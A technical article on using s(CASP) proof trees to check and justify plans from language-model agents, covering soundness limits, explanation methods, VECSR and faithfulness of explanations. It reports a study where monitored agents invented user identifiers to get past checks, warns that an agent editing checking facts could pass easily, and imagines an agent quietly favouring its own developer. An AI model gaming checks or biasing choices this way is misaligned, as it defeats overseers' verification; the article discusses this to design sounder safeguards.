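The search for `safe(db_old)` leads to `safe(backup(db_old))` and so on, never repeating a goal, so it runs forever. The program's only stable model contains no `safe` statement, but the query `?- not safe(db_old).` also runs forever because its dual rule leads through the same chain of goals.

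If someone stops a search after an hour, it has not shown whether the query succeeds or fails, so an agent that deletes something because the check timed out is acting without a justification. Marple and colleagues still think giving up guaranteed termination is worthwhile. A system that always stops can accept only problems that an algorithm can decide in every case, while s(ASP) can often solve individual cases of harder problems.

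### How far the theorem applies to s(CASP)

Marple and colleagues proved their theorem before s(CASP) existed, and it does not cover numerical constraints. In their 2021 paper on the event calculus, Arias and colleagues cite the theorem and add what they call "reasons supporting the soundness" of the extended system. They explain that, in the construction of the dual rules, De Morgan's laws preserve the stable models but Clark's completion in general does not. For the two services that each run only if the other runs, the completion also allows a model in which both run. The interpreter rules this model out by making positive loops fail. Soundness thus depends on the dual rules, the consistency check and the interpreter.

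To negate a constraint, s(CASP) must express its opposite as a finite list of alternatives. For example, the opposite of X < Y is X ≥ Y, and for numbers, the opposite of X = Y is X < Y or X > Y. If no such list exists, the system makes what Arias and colleagues describe as a best effort. They chose a solver that calculates with exact fractions over a faster one that uses floating-point numbers, because rounding could make results wrong.

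The `forall` test is the least secure part. The soundness proof includes a lemma that `forall` succeeds exactly when its goal holds for every value, but the argument covers only lists of excluded values, not numerical ranges, for which s(CASP) uses a different algorithm. According to Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues, the existing implementation does not support rules such as `p(X, Y, Z, T) :- X < Y, Z < T.`, in which the variables form two unconnected groups.

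### Independent checks

A proof checker, a small separate program that verifies each answer, can guard against errors in a solver. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes two such checkers for clingo, the solver that xclingo uses. AI agents wrote both checkers, along with machine-checked proofs that they are correct. Both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs about answer sets (another name for stable models). The work also uncovered a defect that made clasp, clingo's search component, sometimes report that no solution existed when one did.

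Philipp points out that a claimed answer set is easy to check, but a claim that none exists gives a checker nothing to inspect. For such claims, clingo therefore has to supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a checker can follow. The certificate doesn't cover the earlier step in which clingo replaces variables with constants. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* that errors in that step could go unnoticed. They built a checker for the corresponding step in first-order logic.

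Nobody appears to have published an independent checker for s(CASP) trees. A checker would have to confirm that every line follows from a rule and that the answers under each `forall` cover all values. s(CASP) does not replace variables in advance, so it avoids the gap that Van Caudenberg and colleagues describe. But it generates the dual rules and the consistency check, and a checker would have to verify these too.

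As a partial substitute, for finite programs, a user can give clingo the same program and require a complete stable model that includes every positive statement in the partial model and excludes every negated one. If clingo finds one, the test from the first section can confirm it. This verifies the answer but not the individual steps of the tree.

### Some stable model or every stable model

A tree guarantees that its conclusion holds in one stable model, which can be much weaker than holding in all of them. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, the survey by Thomas Eiter, Tobias Geibinger and Zeynep Saribatur, illustrates this with a program based on the fairy tale about the Bremen town musicians. Being a musician saves an old donkey from sale, and any donkey that escapes sale counts as a musician:

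```
sold(D) :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
old(D) :- donkey(D), age(D, A), A > 10.
donkey(d).
age(d, 15).
```

The query `?- sold(d).` succeeds. In its tree, one reason for the sale is that there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, and the support for that reason is "it is assumed that 'sold' holds (for d)". The sale thus rests partly on the assumption that it takes place. The query `?- musician(d).` succeeds in the same way. A tree with such a leaf shows that the rules permit the conclusion, but not that they require it.

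A tree without assumption leaves proves the stronger result that its root holds in every stable model. The tree's facts hold in every stable model, and the rest can be checked line by line from the leaves up. If all the conditions of a rule hold in every stable model, so does its head, and if every rule for a statement has a failing condition, no stable model contains the statement. To confirm that the tree has no assumptions, the reader has to follow each "justified above" back to its original proof, which may contain one.

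The reverse does not hold, because an assumption leaf can appear even where the rules leave no choice. The survey extends the donkey program with a minimum age for musicians:

```
:- musician(D), age(D, A), A < 21.
```

The donkey is 15, so the program now has only one stable model, in which the donkey is sold. The assumption still appears in the tree because s(CASP) proves the query before it runs the consistency check, and the rules for `sold` and `musician` haven't changed.

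A user can also check whether a conclusion holds in every stable model by querying its negation. The query `?- not sold(d).` succeeds on the original program and fails on the extended one. Since the extended program is finite and `?- sold(d).` succeeds on it, the failure shows that the rules require the sale. But s(CASP) returns trees only for queries that succeed, so it gives no justification for this stronger conclusion.

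The difference disappears if a program has exactly one stable model. The office program has only one because it contains no loop through negation. Its tree for `not in_use(db_old)` is therefore as strong as a proof from these rules can be, although a false or missing fact can still make the conclusion wrong. People who write rules for plan checks can keep this advantage by avoiding even loops.

### What the tree leaves out

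A tree contains only one proof. Suppose the office program also recorded that billing reads `db_new`. The tree for `in_use(db_new)` would name only one of the two services, and an administrator who disconnected that service would find the database still in use. s(CASP) can produce the other proof, but only if the user asks for another answer. Arias and colleagues explain that each answer comes with its own tree.

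The tree also gives little information about rival conclusions. In the donkey example, the assumption leaf is the only sign that the donkey could have been a musician, and a reader has to run another query to check whether it could.

People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The survey cites an argument by Miller from 2019 that explanations should answer questions of this contrastive kind. For the donkey program with the age limit, the question could be why the donkey is sold instead of becoming a musician. A framework that Eiter and colleagues published in 2023 answers it by looking for a similar program in which the donkey is a musician. If the facts have to stay the same, the explanation has these parts:

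- The rules for `sold` and `old` lead to the sale.
- The rule for `musician` could have made the donkey a musician.
- The age limit prevented this, and without it the donkey could be a musician.

An s(CASP) tree for the sale cannot represent the second and third points. The age limit can appear under the global constraints, but the tree does not identify it as the rule that decided between the two outcomes.

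### Other explanation methods for ASP

Most other methods for explaining the results of answer set programs start from a complete stable model that a solver has already found. The survey shows how two of them explain the donkey's sale. One of them, xclingo, builds a support graph, which links each statement to the positive conditions of the rule that derived it. The graph connects the sale to the facts that `d` is a donkey and that `d` is old. It leaves out the condition that `d` is not a musician, because support graphs cover only statements in the stable model.

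Off-line justifications are graphs that derive a statement step by step and include negated conditions. xASP2 implements an extended version of them. It first computes which statements are false in every stable model, using an approximation that may miss some, and then looks for a smallest set of further statements that it has to assume false. It adds `musician(d)` to the explanation and marks its falsity as an assumption, so a reader can tell which statements have been established as false and which are only assumed false.

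Argument-based justifications treat a derivation as an argument that others can attack. Here the argument that the donkey is a musician and the argument for its sale attack each other, and the graph shows attacks as well as supports. Causal justifications use a kind of algebra in which multiplication joins causes that act together and addition separates alternatives. If both services read `db_new`, the explanation of `in_use(db_new)` is roughly

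```
service(billing) * reads(billing, db_new)
  + service(reports) * reads(reports, db_new)
```

This formula includes the alternative that a single s(CASP) tree omits.

The tools also differ in the kinds of rules they accept. A disjunctive rule has a head with alternatives, such as "sold or musician". A choice rule selects a permitted number of statements from a list. Weak constraints give penalties to undesirable solutions, and aggregates count or add things up. The survey compares the methods as follows, with a dash where it lists no tool:

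| Method and tool | Explains negated statements | Answers "why this rather than that?" directly | Disjunction | Choice rules | Weak constraints | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed proof, s(CASP) | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Off-line justifications, xASP2 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Argument-based justifications, LABAS | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Causal justifications | yes | no | – | – | – | – |
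| Support graphs, xclingo | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contrastive explanations | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |

s(CASP) looks weak on language features, but programmers can work around some of the gaps. An even loop can replace a simple choice rule, and a recursive rule can replace some aggregates. In their 2018 paper, Arias and colleagues add up the length of a travelling salesman's route with a recursive rule, where a conventional ASP program would use a sum. An office rule that allows at most two deletions per plan could count the deletions in the same way. Among the methods in the survey, s(CASP) is also the exception in explaining programs without first replacing their variables, so its trees can justify the values it finds for them.

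Preferences are harder to justify, because an office that wants the cheapest valid plan needs to know that no cheaper one exists. The survey found no explanation method designed for this question, although a user can instead ask why a program that requires a lower cost has no stable model. Philipp's checkers can confirm that a solution from clingo is optimal, but the certificate is a long list of solver steps and contains no short reason that an administrator could read.

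## How can a plan be checked and justified with s(CASP)?

An office that accepts any valid plan needs a much simpler proof than one that requires the cheapest plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests plans from language models with a small program that checks the syntax and preconditions of every action and whether the plan reaches the goal. s(CASP) can make the same checks and produce a proof tree that records why each one succeeded.

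### Encoding states and actions

The deletion rule from the first section, `may_delete(D) :- archived(D), not in_use(D).`, is not enough for a plan. The condition `archived(db_old)` is false before the copy and true after it, and the rule has no place for a point in the plan. The version below describes a state by the list of actions that the agent has taken so far, with the latest action first:

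```
allowed(copy(D), _) :- database(D).
allowed(delete(D), Past) :- holds(archived(D), Past), not in_use(D).

adds(copy(D), archived(D)).
adds(delete(D), freed(D)).

holds(F, [A|_]) :- adds(A, F).
holds(F, [A|Past]) :- holds(F, Past), not removes(A, F).
```

In the list `[A|Past]`, A is the first element and Past is the rest. The underscore stands for a value that does not matter. The `allowed` rules give the preconditions and the `adds` facts give the effects. `freed(D)` means that D no longer takes up disk space.

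The two `holds` rules define what is true in a state. Under the first, a condition holds if the latest action added it. Under the second, a condition holds if it held before the latest action and that action did not remove it. If the agent copies `db_old` and then does something unrelated, `archived(db_old)` still holds by the second rule. Neither office action removes anything, but if the agent could also erase archive copies, the program would need a line such as `removes(purge(D), archived(D)).` The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Here, default negation handles it with one rule for all conditions and actions.

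The predicates `service` and `reads` do not depend on past actions, so they stay fixed while the plan runs. The program cannot represent a service that starts reading a database halfway through.

Three more rules define a valid plan:

```
valid(Plan) :- check(Plan, []).
check([], Past) :- holds(freed(db_old), Past).
check([A|Rest], Past) :- allowed(A, Past), check(Rest, [A|Past]).
```

`check` takes the first action, tests its preconditions, moves it to the list of past actions and continues with the rest. When no actions are left, it tests the goal. A plan fails if it contains an action that the program does not define, such as `erase(db_old)`, because no `allowed` rule matches it.

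### Finding a plan and checking one

The same rules can serve two different queries:

```
?- valid(Plan).
?- valid([copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]).
```

In the first query the plan is a variable, and s(CASP) has to find it. In the second the language model has supplied the plan, and s(CASP) only has to check it.

With this program, the first query would never finish. s(CASP) tries rules in order, and the rule for copying comes first. It would copy `db_old`, find that the goal does not hold yet, and keep copying it without ever trying to delete anything. Each call contains a longer list of past actions, so the interpreter does not detect a loop. A planner therefore needs a way to avoid states it has already visited, and usually guidance on which action to try next. The second query needs neither, because the list of remaining actions gets shorter with every step.

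ASP programs for conventional solvers allow a similar division. In *PDDL+ Planning via Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2016), a single rule allows any action to occur at any time step, and the other rules describe the problem. Replacing that rule with facts that name the proposed actions turns the planner into a checker. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) uses s(CASP) to check whether a drone is ready to fly.

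### The tree for the database plan

For the plan `[copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]`, the query succeeds. The following tree is built by hand from the rules above and is not s(CASP) output. It omits auxiliary predicates and `forall`, and the comments after the percent signs mark the leaves:

```
valid([copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]) :-
  check([copy(db_old), delete(db_old)], []) :-
    allowed(copy(db_old), []) :-
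      database(db_old).                          % fact
    check([delete(db_old)], [copy(db_old)]) :-
      allowed(delete(db_old), [copy(db_old)]) :-
        holds(archived(db_old), [copy(db_old)]) :-
          adds(copy(db_old), archived(db_old)).  % effect
        not in_use(db_old) :-
          not service(S),                        % absence
          service(billing),                      % fact
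          not reads(billing, db_old),            % absence
          service(reports),                      % fact
          not reads(reports, db_old).            % absence
      check([], [delete(db_old), copy(db_old)]) :-
        holds(freed(db_old), [delete(db_old), copy(db_old)]) :-
          adds(delete(db_old), freed(db_old)).   % effect
global_constraint.
```

In the line `not service(S)`, S stands for anything other than billing and reports. The tree has no assumption leaves, so its conclusion holds in every stable model. The tree contains nothing about how the language model arrived at the plan.

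The leaves depend on different people and systems. The three facts come from the model that read the company's documents. The two effects come from the action rules, whose author assumed that a copy always succeeds. The three absences depend on the extracted facts being complete, and one of them, `not reads(billing, db_old)`, is false in the real office, even though the tree is a correct proof from the program.

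s(CASP) can build the whole tree before the agent does anything. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, compare checks before execution with checks at runtime. A check before execution can reject a plan before any irreversible step, but it needs the complete plan. A runtime check can handle plans that the agent makes up as it goes along, but it cannot examine actions that the agent has not yet proposed. The office could use both: check the full plan first, then confirm that the archive copy exists just before the deletion.

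### Why a plan fails

When a plan fails the check, s(CASP) returns no tree for `valid`. A user can get one by querying the negation. Suppose the agent proposes the two actions in the wrong order. The query `?- not valid([delete(db_old), copy(db_old)]).` succeeds, and its tree, again built by hand and abridged, leads to the failed precondition:

```
not valid([delete(db_old), copy(db_old)]) :-
  not check([delete(db_old), copy(db_old)], []) :-
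    not allowed(delete(db_old), []) :-
      not holds(archived(db_old), []).
```

The empty list means that the failure occurs at the first step, and the leaf shows that no archive copy exists at that point. The tree comes from the dual rules, under which a plan fails if its first action is not allowed, or if that action is allowed and the rest of the plan fails.

*Avoiding the Clause Order Hassle in s(CASP)* (2022) uses the same technique to explain why two people are not siblings. s(CASP) gives only one reason for a negation, even when several exist, so the reason it gives may be the least important.

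In the office program, for example, if the agent proposes to copy and delete `db_new`, the justification for the negated query is that `db_new` cannot be shown to be a database, because the program's only database fact is `database(db_old)`. If an administrator added the missing fact and ran the query again, the tree would give a much better reason for leaving `db_new` alone, namely that the reports service reads it. Anyone who uses such trees to repair a plan has to repeat the full check after each correction.

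The failed precondition could also go back to the language model as feedback, but a blocked agent can try to get around the checks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents using the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B handled customer transactions while a monitor intercepted up to 94% of their non-compliant actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get past the checks. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result as very low, but it suggests that an office agent should not be able to edit the facts used to check its plans, because adding a fact can be an easy way to pass.

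### Plans in continuous time

The lists of past actions record the order of events but not when they happen. Tudor (2025), in *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, tried adding a numbered time step to each fact about a simulated apartment. The resulting programs looped over infinite time, so she left the time steps out.

The event calculus treats time more systematically. It describes the world through events, which happen at particular times, and fluents, which are conditions that can change. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Hall, Varanasi and colleagues, 2021) uses it with s(CASP) to examine requirements for aircraft. One requirement is that if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot requests an open cargo door, the door must open within ten seconds. The request is an event, while the positions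 of the door and aircraft are fluents. In the encoding, the request starts the fluent "door open" only if the aircraft is on the ground at that time.

The event calculus has its own rule for unchanged conditions:

```
holdsAt(F, T2) :-
    happens(E, T1), initiates(E, F, T1),
    T1 #< T2, not stoppedIn(T1, F, T2).
```

A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and nothing stopped it in between. If someone turns a light on at time 10 and off at time 20, s(CASP) can be asked when the light is on, and it answers with the range T > 10 and T ≤ 20. An office could likewise ask when an archive copy exists and allow the deletion only during that period. Arias and colleagues developed this encoding, and *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) counts it among the few fully automated, general-purpose methods that can reason about continuous change.

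Continuous time can also keep a search from ending. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges a fee once, as soon as an account falls below 1,000. If a withdrawal at time 20 lowers the balance to 500, the new balance holds at every time after 20, but there is no first moment after 20. To prove that the bank charges the fee at some time, s(CASP) has to rule out an earlier charge, then a still earlier one, and so on forever. Vašíček and colleagues solve this by having the bank charge the fee after a short fixed delay. They also add an option to s(CASP) that recognises the pattern, stops the search and warns the user.

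In those experiments, events triggered by rules, such as the bank fee, were the main cause of endless searches. A plan whose actions have fixed times avoids this cause unless those actions trigger further events under the rules.

### VECSR, a planner for household tasks

*VECSR* (Tudor, Arias and Gupta, 2025) uses s(CASP) to find and carry out plans in VirtualHome, a simulator of apartments. VirtualHome accepts commands such as "grab remote", so a planner does not have to control a robot's individual movements. It also supplies the state of the apartment as a graph of objects and their relationships. VECSR (Virtually Embodied Common Sense Reasoning System) converts this graph into facts, adds general rules about objects and actions, queries s(CASP) for a plan, and sends the plan's actions to the simulator.

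A user defines a task by the conditions that should hold at the end. For "pick up a phone", the agent has to be holding a phone, and it does not matter whether it is sitting or standing. The planning loop works as follows:

1. If the current state contains all the required conditions, the plan is complete.
2. Otherwise, s(CASP) chooses an action that the rules suggest for this goal and whose preconditions hold. To sit on a couch, for example, the agent must first be close to it.
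3. s(CASP) works out the state after the action and rejects the action if this state has occurred before.
4. It adds the action to the plan and repeats the procedure from the new state.

The program stores conditions that can change, such as which lamps are on, in lists that it updates after each action. It treats an object's type and general properties as fixed.

Tudor and colleagues wrote the rules for ten tasks, ranging from going to sleep to changing bed linen. They then picked another 55 tasks at random from VirtualHome's collection, and VECSR solved 39 (71%) without any new rules. Six of the 16 failures involved opening something, which none of the original ten tasks had required, and adding one action to the program would cover them.

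Speed was a bigger obstacle. The simulator produced nearly 3,000 lines of facts, and the more complicated tasks took days. Tudor and colleagues shortened the program in three ways before each run:

- They kept only the facts about relevant rooms, such as the bathroom for brushing teeth.
- They removed rules that the query could not reach.
- They chose the objects for the task in advance, such as one book to read, and removed facts about the others.

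Together these steps cut the average time from 408.53 to 2.74 seconds. These averages cover different tasks because they exclude runs that exceeded ten minutes. Only five tasks finished in time with the full program, while all ten did with the shortened one. For the five tasks that finished with both programs, the average fell further, from 408.53 to about 0.71 seconds. Choosing the objects in advance contributed the most. It was the only one of the three steps that brought all ten tasks under ten minutes by itself, with an average of 7.59 seconds.

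### Is every VECSR plan correct?

Tudor and colleagues compared VECSR with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. They gave GPT-4o the name of a task and a worked example of a similar one, but no information about the apartment. Twelve people then marked each of its ten plans as correct or incorrect. The paper reports an average correctness of 65.91%, but the ten scores in its results average 62.5%.

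Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The raters accepted GPT-4o's plan for brushing teeth in 92% of cases and its plan for washing teeth in only 17%, although the two tasks are almost the same. The plan for washing teeth turned off the tap before the final rinse. Tudor and colleagues could not find any error in the plan for "Read", which scored 67%.

The raters did not judge VECSR's plans. Tudor and colleagues give these plans a score of 100% because the program accepts a plan only if every action is legal and the required conditions hold at the end, which makes each plan "correct by definition". This is a sound argument that the plans are valid with respect to the program, but the raters judged whether a plan accomplished the task as they understood it. In an earlier study of VirtualHome by Huang and colleagues, raters accepted only 70% of plans written by people, so raters might well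 have objected to some of VECSR's plans too.

A plan can meet the definition of correctness and still be bad. The required conditions may omit something the user wants, such as a closed fridge door, and the program accepts any final state that contains the listed conditions. The action rules may also lack a precondition. In the office example, `freed(db_old)` holds after the deletion even if billing has stopped working.

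VECSR's facts about the apartment came directly from the simulator, so the results do not show how well the method works with facts extracted by a neural model, which the office agent has to rely on. The evaluation covered plans and running times, but not the usefulness of the justification trees that s(CASP) can produce for those plans.

### Can removing facts change the answer?

Removing facts from a program can create new conclusions if the program uses default negation; without it, removing facts can only eliminate conclusions. VECSR's rules treat anything that can be grabbed as movable unless the program states otherwise. If the shortened program omits the statement that a certain bowl cannot be moved, s(CASP) derives that it can be.

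The consequences could be worse in the office. Suppose the extraction had found `reads(billing, db_old)`, but someone sped up the check by loading only the facts about the reporting department. The condition `not in_use(db_old)` would then succeed, and the deletion would pass the check. If `service(billing)` were also missing, billing would not appear in the tree, and an administrator reading it would have no reason to suspect that facts were missing.

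Removing rules that the query cannot reach is safer. In a family-tree program, for instance, a query about nieces does not need the facts about who is male. Tudor's earlier system used a graph of which predicates depend on which others to find the rules to remove. This cut the computing time for the task of fetching a remote control from almost four hours to 0.55 seconds. The answer stays the same as long as the graph follows negated conditions as well as positive ones, because the program then keeps every fact that could make a `not` condition fail. But a global constraint outside the graph can still make the full program inconsistent, and the shortened program would not reveal this.

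Selecting facts by room or by object provides no such guarantee. Tudor and colleagues report how fast the shortened programs ran but not whether they reached the same conclusions as the full ones. For a plan check, a fact should be removed only if it cannot affect any negated condition in the proof. In the office, this means keeping every `service` and `reads` fact, even those about databases the plan does not use.

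### How valid are plans from language models without a checker?

GPT-4o's results in the VECSR study are a poor guide to what newer models can do. In tests of newer models by Corrêa and colleagues, the strongest solved 245 of 360 tasks. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Performance varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, which involves planning for exploration vehicles.

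Names still affect the models. When random strings replaced all names, the number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1. This matters for checking plans in companies, where the names of databases and services may mean little to a model. s(CASP) applies the rules the same way whatever the names are.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the office agent's situation in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language, 40 of which had a solution, and checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all from 2024 or early 2025, and deliberately chose models not trained for long reasoning.

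In the offline tests, a model had to return a complete plan. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, or 78%. In the online tests, an agent acted through tools, could check the current state at any time, and failed as soon as it tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. GPT-4o also had the best online result, solving 16 of 40 tasks, or 40%. The online agents mostly acted one step at a time and checked the state before only 7% of their actions. They could have done at least as well as the offline models by reading the task, making a full plan and then carrying it out.

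Most failures came from actions with unmet preconditions, which a plan check can catch. Such actions accounted for 89% of the failed offline plans for solvable tasks and 84% of the failed online attempts. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic did not help. Violated preconditions ended 66% of the attempts with the critic and 67% without it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a sound validator intercept such actions before the agent carries them out.

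The other ten tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. A plan check only partly helps here. If the office program correctly recorded that billing reads `db_old`, no plan could free the space, and s(CASP) would reject every plan the agent proposed. But these rejections would not prove the task impossible, and the search for a plan with `?- valid(Plan).` would still run forever.

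Theory also gives a reason not to leave the check to a language model. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to verify plans longer than those in their training data. The results are favourable for problems where actions never make a condition false, as in the small office program. For planning problems in general, the results indicate that transformers cannot learn a method that works for plans of every length.

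Checking one given sequence of actions is much easier than exhaustive model checking, which examines all the states a system could reach. This is why published figures on the length of plans that formal methods can handle differ so widely. Corrêa and colleagues validated a single given plan with 1,729 steps. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems for language-model agents handle 5 to 30 actions, and tasks with hundreds of actions are beyond exhaustive model checking.

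A plan check in s(CASP) also follows one sequence, although the office encoding is not the most efficient. Each `holds` condition may require a search through all past actions, so a 1,000-step plan with one condition per step could need about half a million lookups, plus the interpreter's bookkeeping. The longest plan in VECSR's ten-task test had 30 steps, and s(CASP) took 14 seconds to find it with the shortened program.

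## Does the tree explain why the language model chose the plan?

s(CASP) built the tree for `[copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]` from the plan and the program, after the language model had chosen the plan. An administrator could easily mistake the tree for the agent's reasoning because it lists a reason for every step.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of an explanation. It is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it shows the model's actual reasoning.

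Readers can't detect the problem by studying the explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. So even if a study found that trees help administrators approve the right plans, it would not show that the trees are faithful.

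### Two questions about one plan

Suppose the office has a third database, `db_test`, which no service reads, and the agent may free space by deleting either `db_test` or `db_old`. The program then needs one more fact, and a goal rule that accepts either database in place of the old one:

```
database(db_test).
check([], Past) :- holds(freed(D), Past).
```

The agent again proposes to copy and delete `db_old`. An administrator who asks why this plan is acceptable can find the answer in the tree. The archive copy exists before the deletion, and the program records no service that uses `db_old`.

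The tree does not show what caused the model to propose the plan. The model may have read a document that calls the database obsolete, reacted to the word "old" in the database's name, or taken the first database on a list. The name is a plausible cause because names affect how well models plan, but s(CASP) does not use the meaning of names, so its tree could never include this reason.

### When the solver chooses the plan

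In some systems, such as STAR for question answering, the language model only translates text into predicates, and s(CASP) works out the answer. VECSR also leaves the choice of plan to s(CASP). Tudor and colleagues write that an s(CASP) proof is both the explanation and the justification of a decision. They contrast this with asking a language model to explain its answer, because the explanation may fit a different solution or be made up.

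For systems of this kind, the claim is largely right because the derivation in the tree produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models write out, likewise notes that translation into symbols avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks. Translation does not help with open-ended reasoning that nobody can put into symbols.

However, the proof tree starts from the facts, so it does not show why the language model extracted `reads(reports, db_new)` and missed what billing reads. It also leaves out parts of the search. If s(CASP) picks a database with the query `?- database(D), not in_use(D).`, it returns `db_old` first only because the fact about `db_old` comes before the one about `db_test`. The tree does not show that this order determined the choice.

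Jacovi and Goldberg expect gaps like this because any explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information. They therefore propose measuring faithfulness by degree. A tree from the solver that chose the plan would rank high on such a scale. They also advise treating the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" as unproven until someone has tested the system. s(CASP) is easy to test by adding or removing a fact and checking whether the answer changes as the tree implies.

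### When the model proposes and the solver checks

The tree shows that the office agent's plan is valid, but it is not evidence of why the model chose that plan. The plan is the only part of the query `?- valid([copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]).` that comes from the model. A careful model, a careless model and a script that picks actions at random would all get the same tree if they proposed this plan.

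Such a tree passes one of the standard tests that Jacovi and Goldberg collect but does badly on another. The first assumes that models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, so a method fails if it explains identical behaviour in different ways. The tree passes only because it doesn't depend on the model at all. The second test is fidelity, the degree to which an explanation can reproduce the model's decisions. The tree does badly on this test because someone who knew the office program could tell which plans would pass the check, but could not predict whether the model would pick `db_old` or `db_test`.

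Feedback from the solver does not make the model's reasons any clearer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes tests of OpenAI's model o1 in a loop with an external verifier. It concludes that nobody outside the company can know how o1 uses the verifier's criticism, because OpenAI does not reveal the text the model generates before its answer. If the office agent revises a rejected plan, the new tree shows that the new plan passes, but not whether the model understood the objection or tried variations until one passed.

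### When a model rewrites the tree as prose

The text from s(CASP)'s templates reads stiffly when a plan is long. A language model can write more smoothly, and Tudor and colleagues mention chatbots that use one to translate predicates back into sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar arrangement as their example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If a separate component trained on sample explanations writes the explanation after the decision, nothing guarantees that its text matches the decision.

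In the office, the line `not reads(billing, db_old)` could turn into any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the prose | What happened to the line |
|---|---|
| "The program has no record of billing reading the old database." | It kept its meaning. |
| "Billing does not read the old database." | A missing record became a fact about the office. |
| "The agent chose the old database because no service needs it." | It acquired a motive that appears nowhere in the tree. |

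The third sentence is the most misleading because it presents a reason for accepting the plan as the cause of the model's choice. It also sounds the most like an explanation. Administrators who receive text like this should be able to open the proof tree alongside it.

### Is validity enough for an audit?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason not to worry about why a language model chose a plan. In its framework, the model guesses plans and external critics test them. Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and resource limits. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess style and preferences. A plan goes ahead only if all the hard critics accept it, and its guarantee of correctness comes entirely from them.

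Under this arrangement, a plan's validity does not depend on where it came from, just as a mathematical proof is valid no matter who found it. The claim in the paper's title has not held up well, but the argument for external checks does not depend on it, because even strong models sometimes propose invalid plans.

An auditor can check whether an agent broke a rule using only the plan, the rules and the facts. This is a practical advantage because the check needs no access to the model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the full text that their models generate before an answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues computed all their measures from validated plans and actions, not from a model's stated rationale, so they could compare very different agents on the same terms.

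Several plans may be valid, and the choice among them may matter. Suppose the agent can store archive copies with any of three companies, one of which is its own developer, and it picks its developer in 95 out of 100 plans. All 100 trees are correct, but none reveals the pattern. If the office wrote a rule about choosing suppliers, the tree would cite it, but someone has to think of the rule first. Soft critics that look at one plan at a time would not reveal the pattern either.

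Another reply is that the tree cannot show harms that the program has no way to represent. The action `copy(D)` has no argument for the destination, so the tree would be identical whether the agent put the archive on an encrypted drive or in a folder that outsiders can read. The danger would not appear even if every fact in the program were true and complete. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in realistic problems such as planning space missions, where each critic can at best issue a "no objection" certificate from its own point of view.

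The disagreement is therefore about how much of what matters the rules cover. If the permitted actions are few and people understand the possible harms well, a valid plan is nearly all an auditor needs. An agent with broad access to a company's systems will often face choices the rules don't cover, and then knowing its reasons helps an auditor predict what it will do next.

### Changing a fact to see whether the plan changes

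An administrator can investigate those reasons from the outside by changing a fact and watching the plan. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an established method of this kind, called erasure. Researchers delete the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and expect the output to change. Or they delete the unimportant parts and expect it to stay the same. For the office agent, the leaves of the tree take the place of the important parts:

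1. Choose a leaf, such as `not reads(billing, db_old)`, and make it false in the model's documents by adding a clear statement that billing reads `db_old`.
2. Make the same change in the program and run s(CASP) again. The old plan should now fail. If it still passes, the leaf was not essential, and the edit is useless as a test.
3. Give the model the original documents and the edited ones, many times each because its output varies. It should not see the tree or the result of the check.
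4. Compare how often it proposes to delete `db_old`.

If the model proposes the deletion in a share *p* of the runs before the edit and a share *q* afterwards, the difference *p* − *q* measures how strongly the choice depends on the fact. The number means little without other edits for comparison:

| Edit to the documents | Should the choice change if the model relies on the reasons in the tree? |
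|---|---|
| Billing reads `db_old`. | Yes, to `db_test` |
| Billing reads `db_new`. | No |
| Billing stopped reading `db_old` last year. | No |
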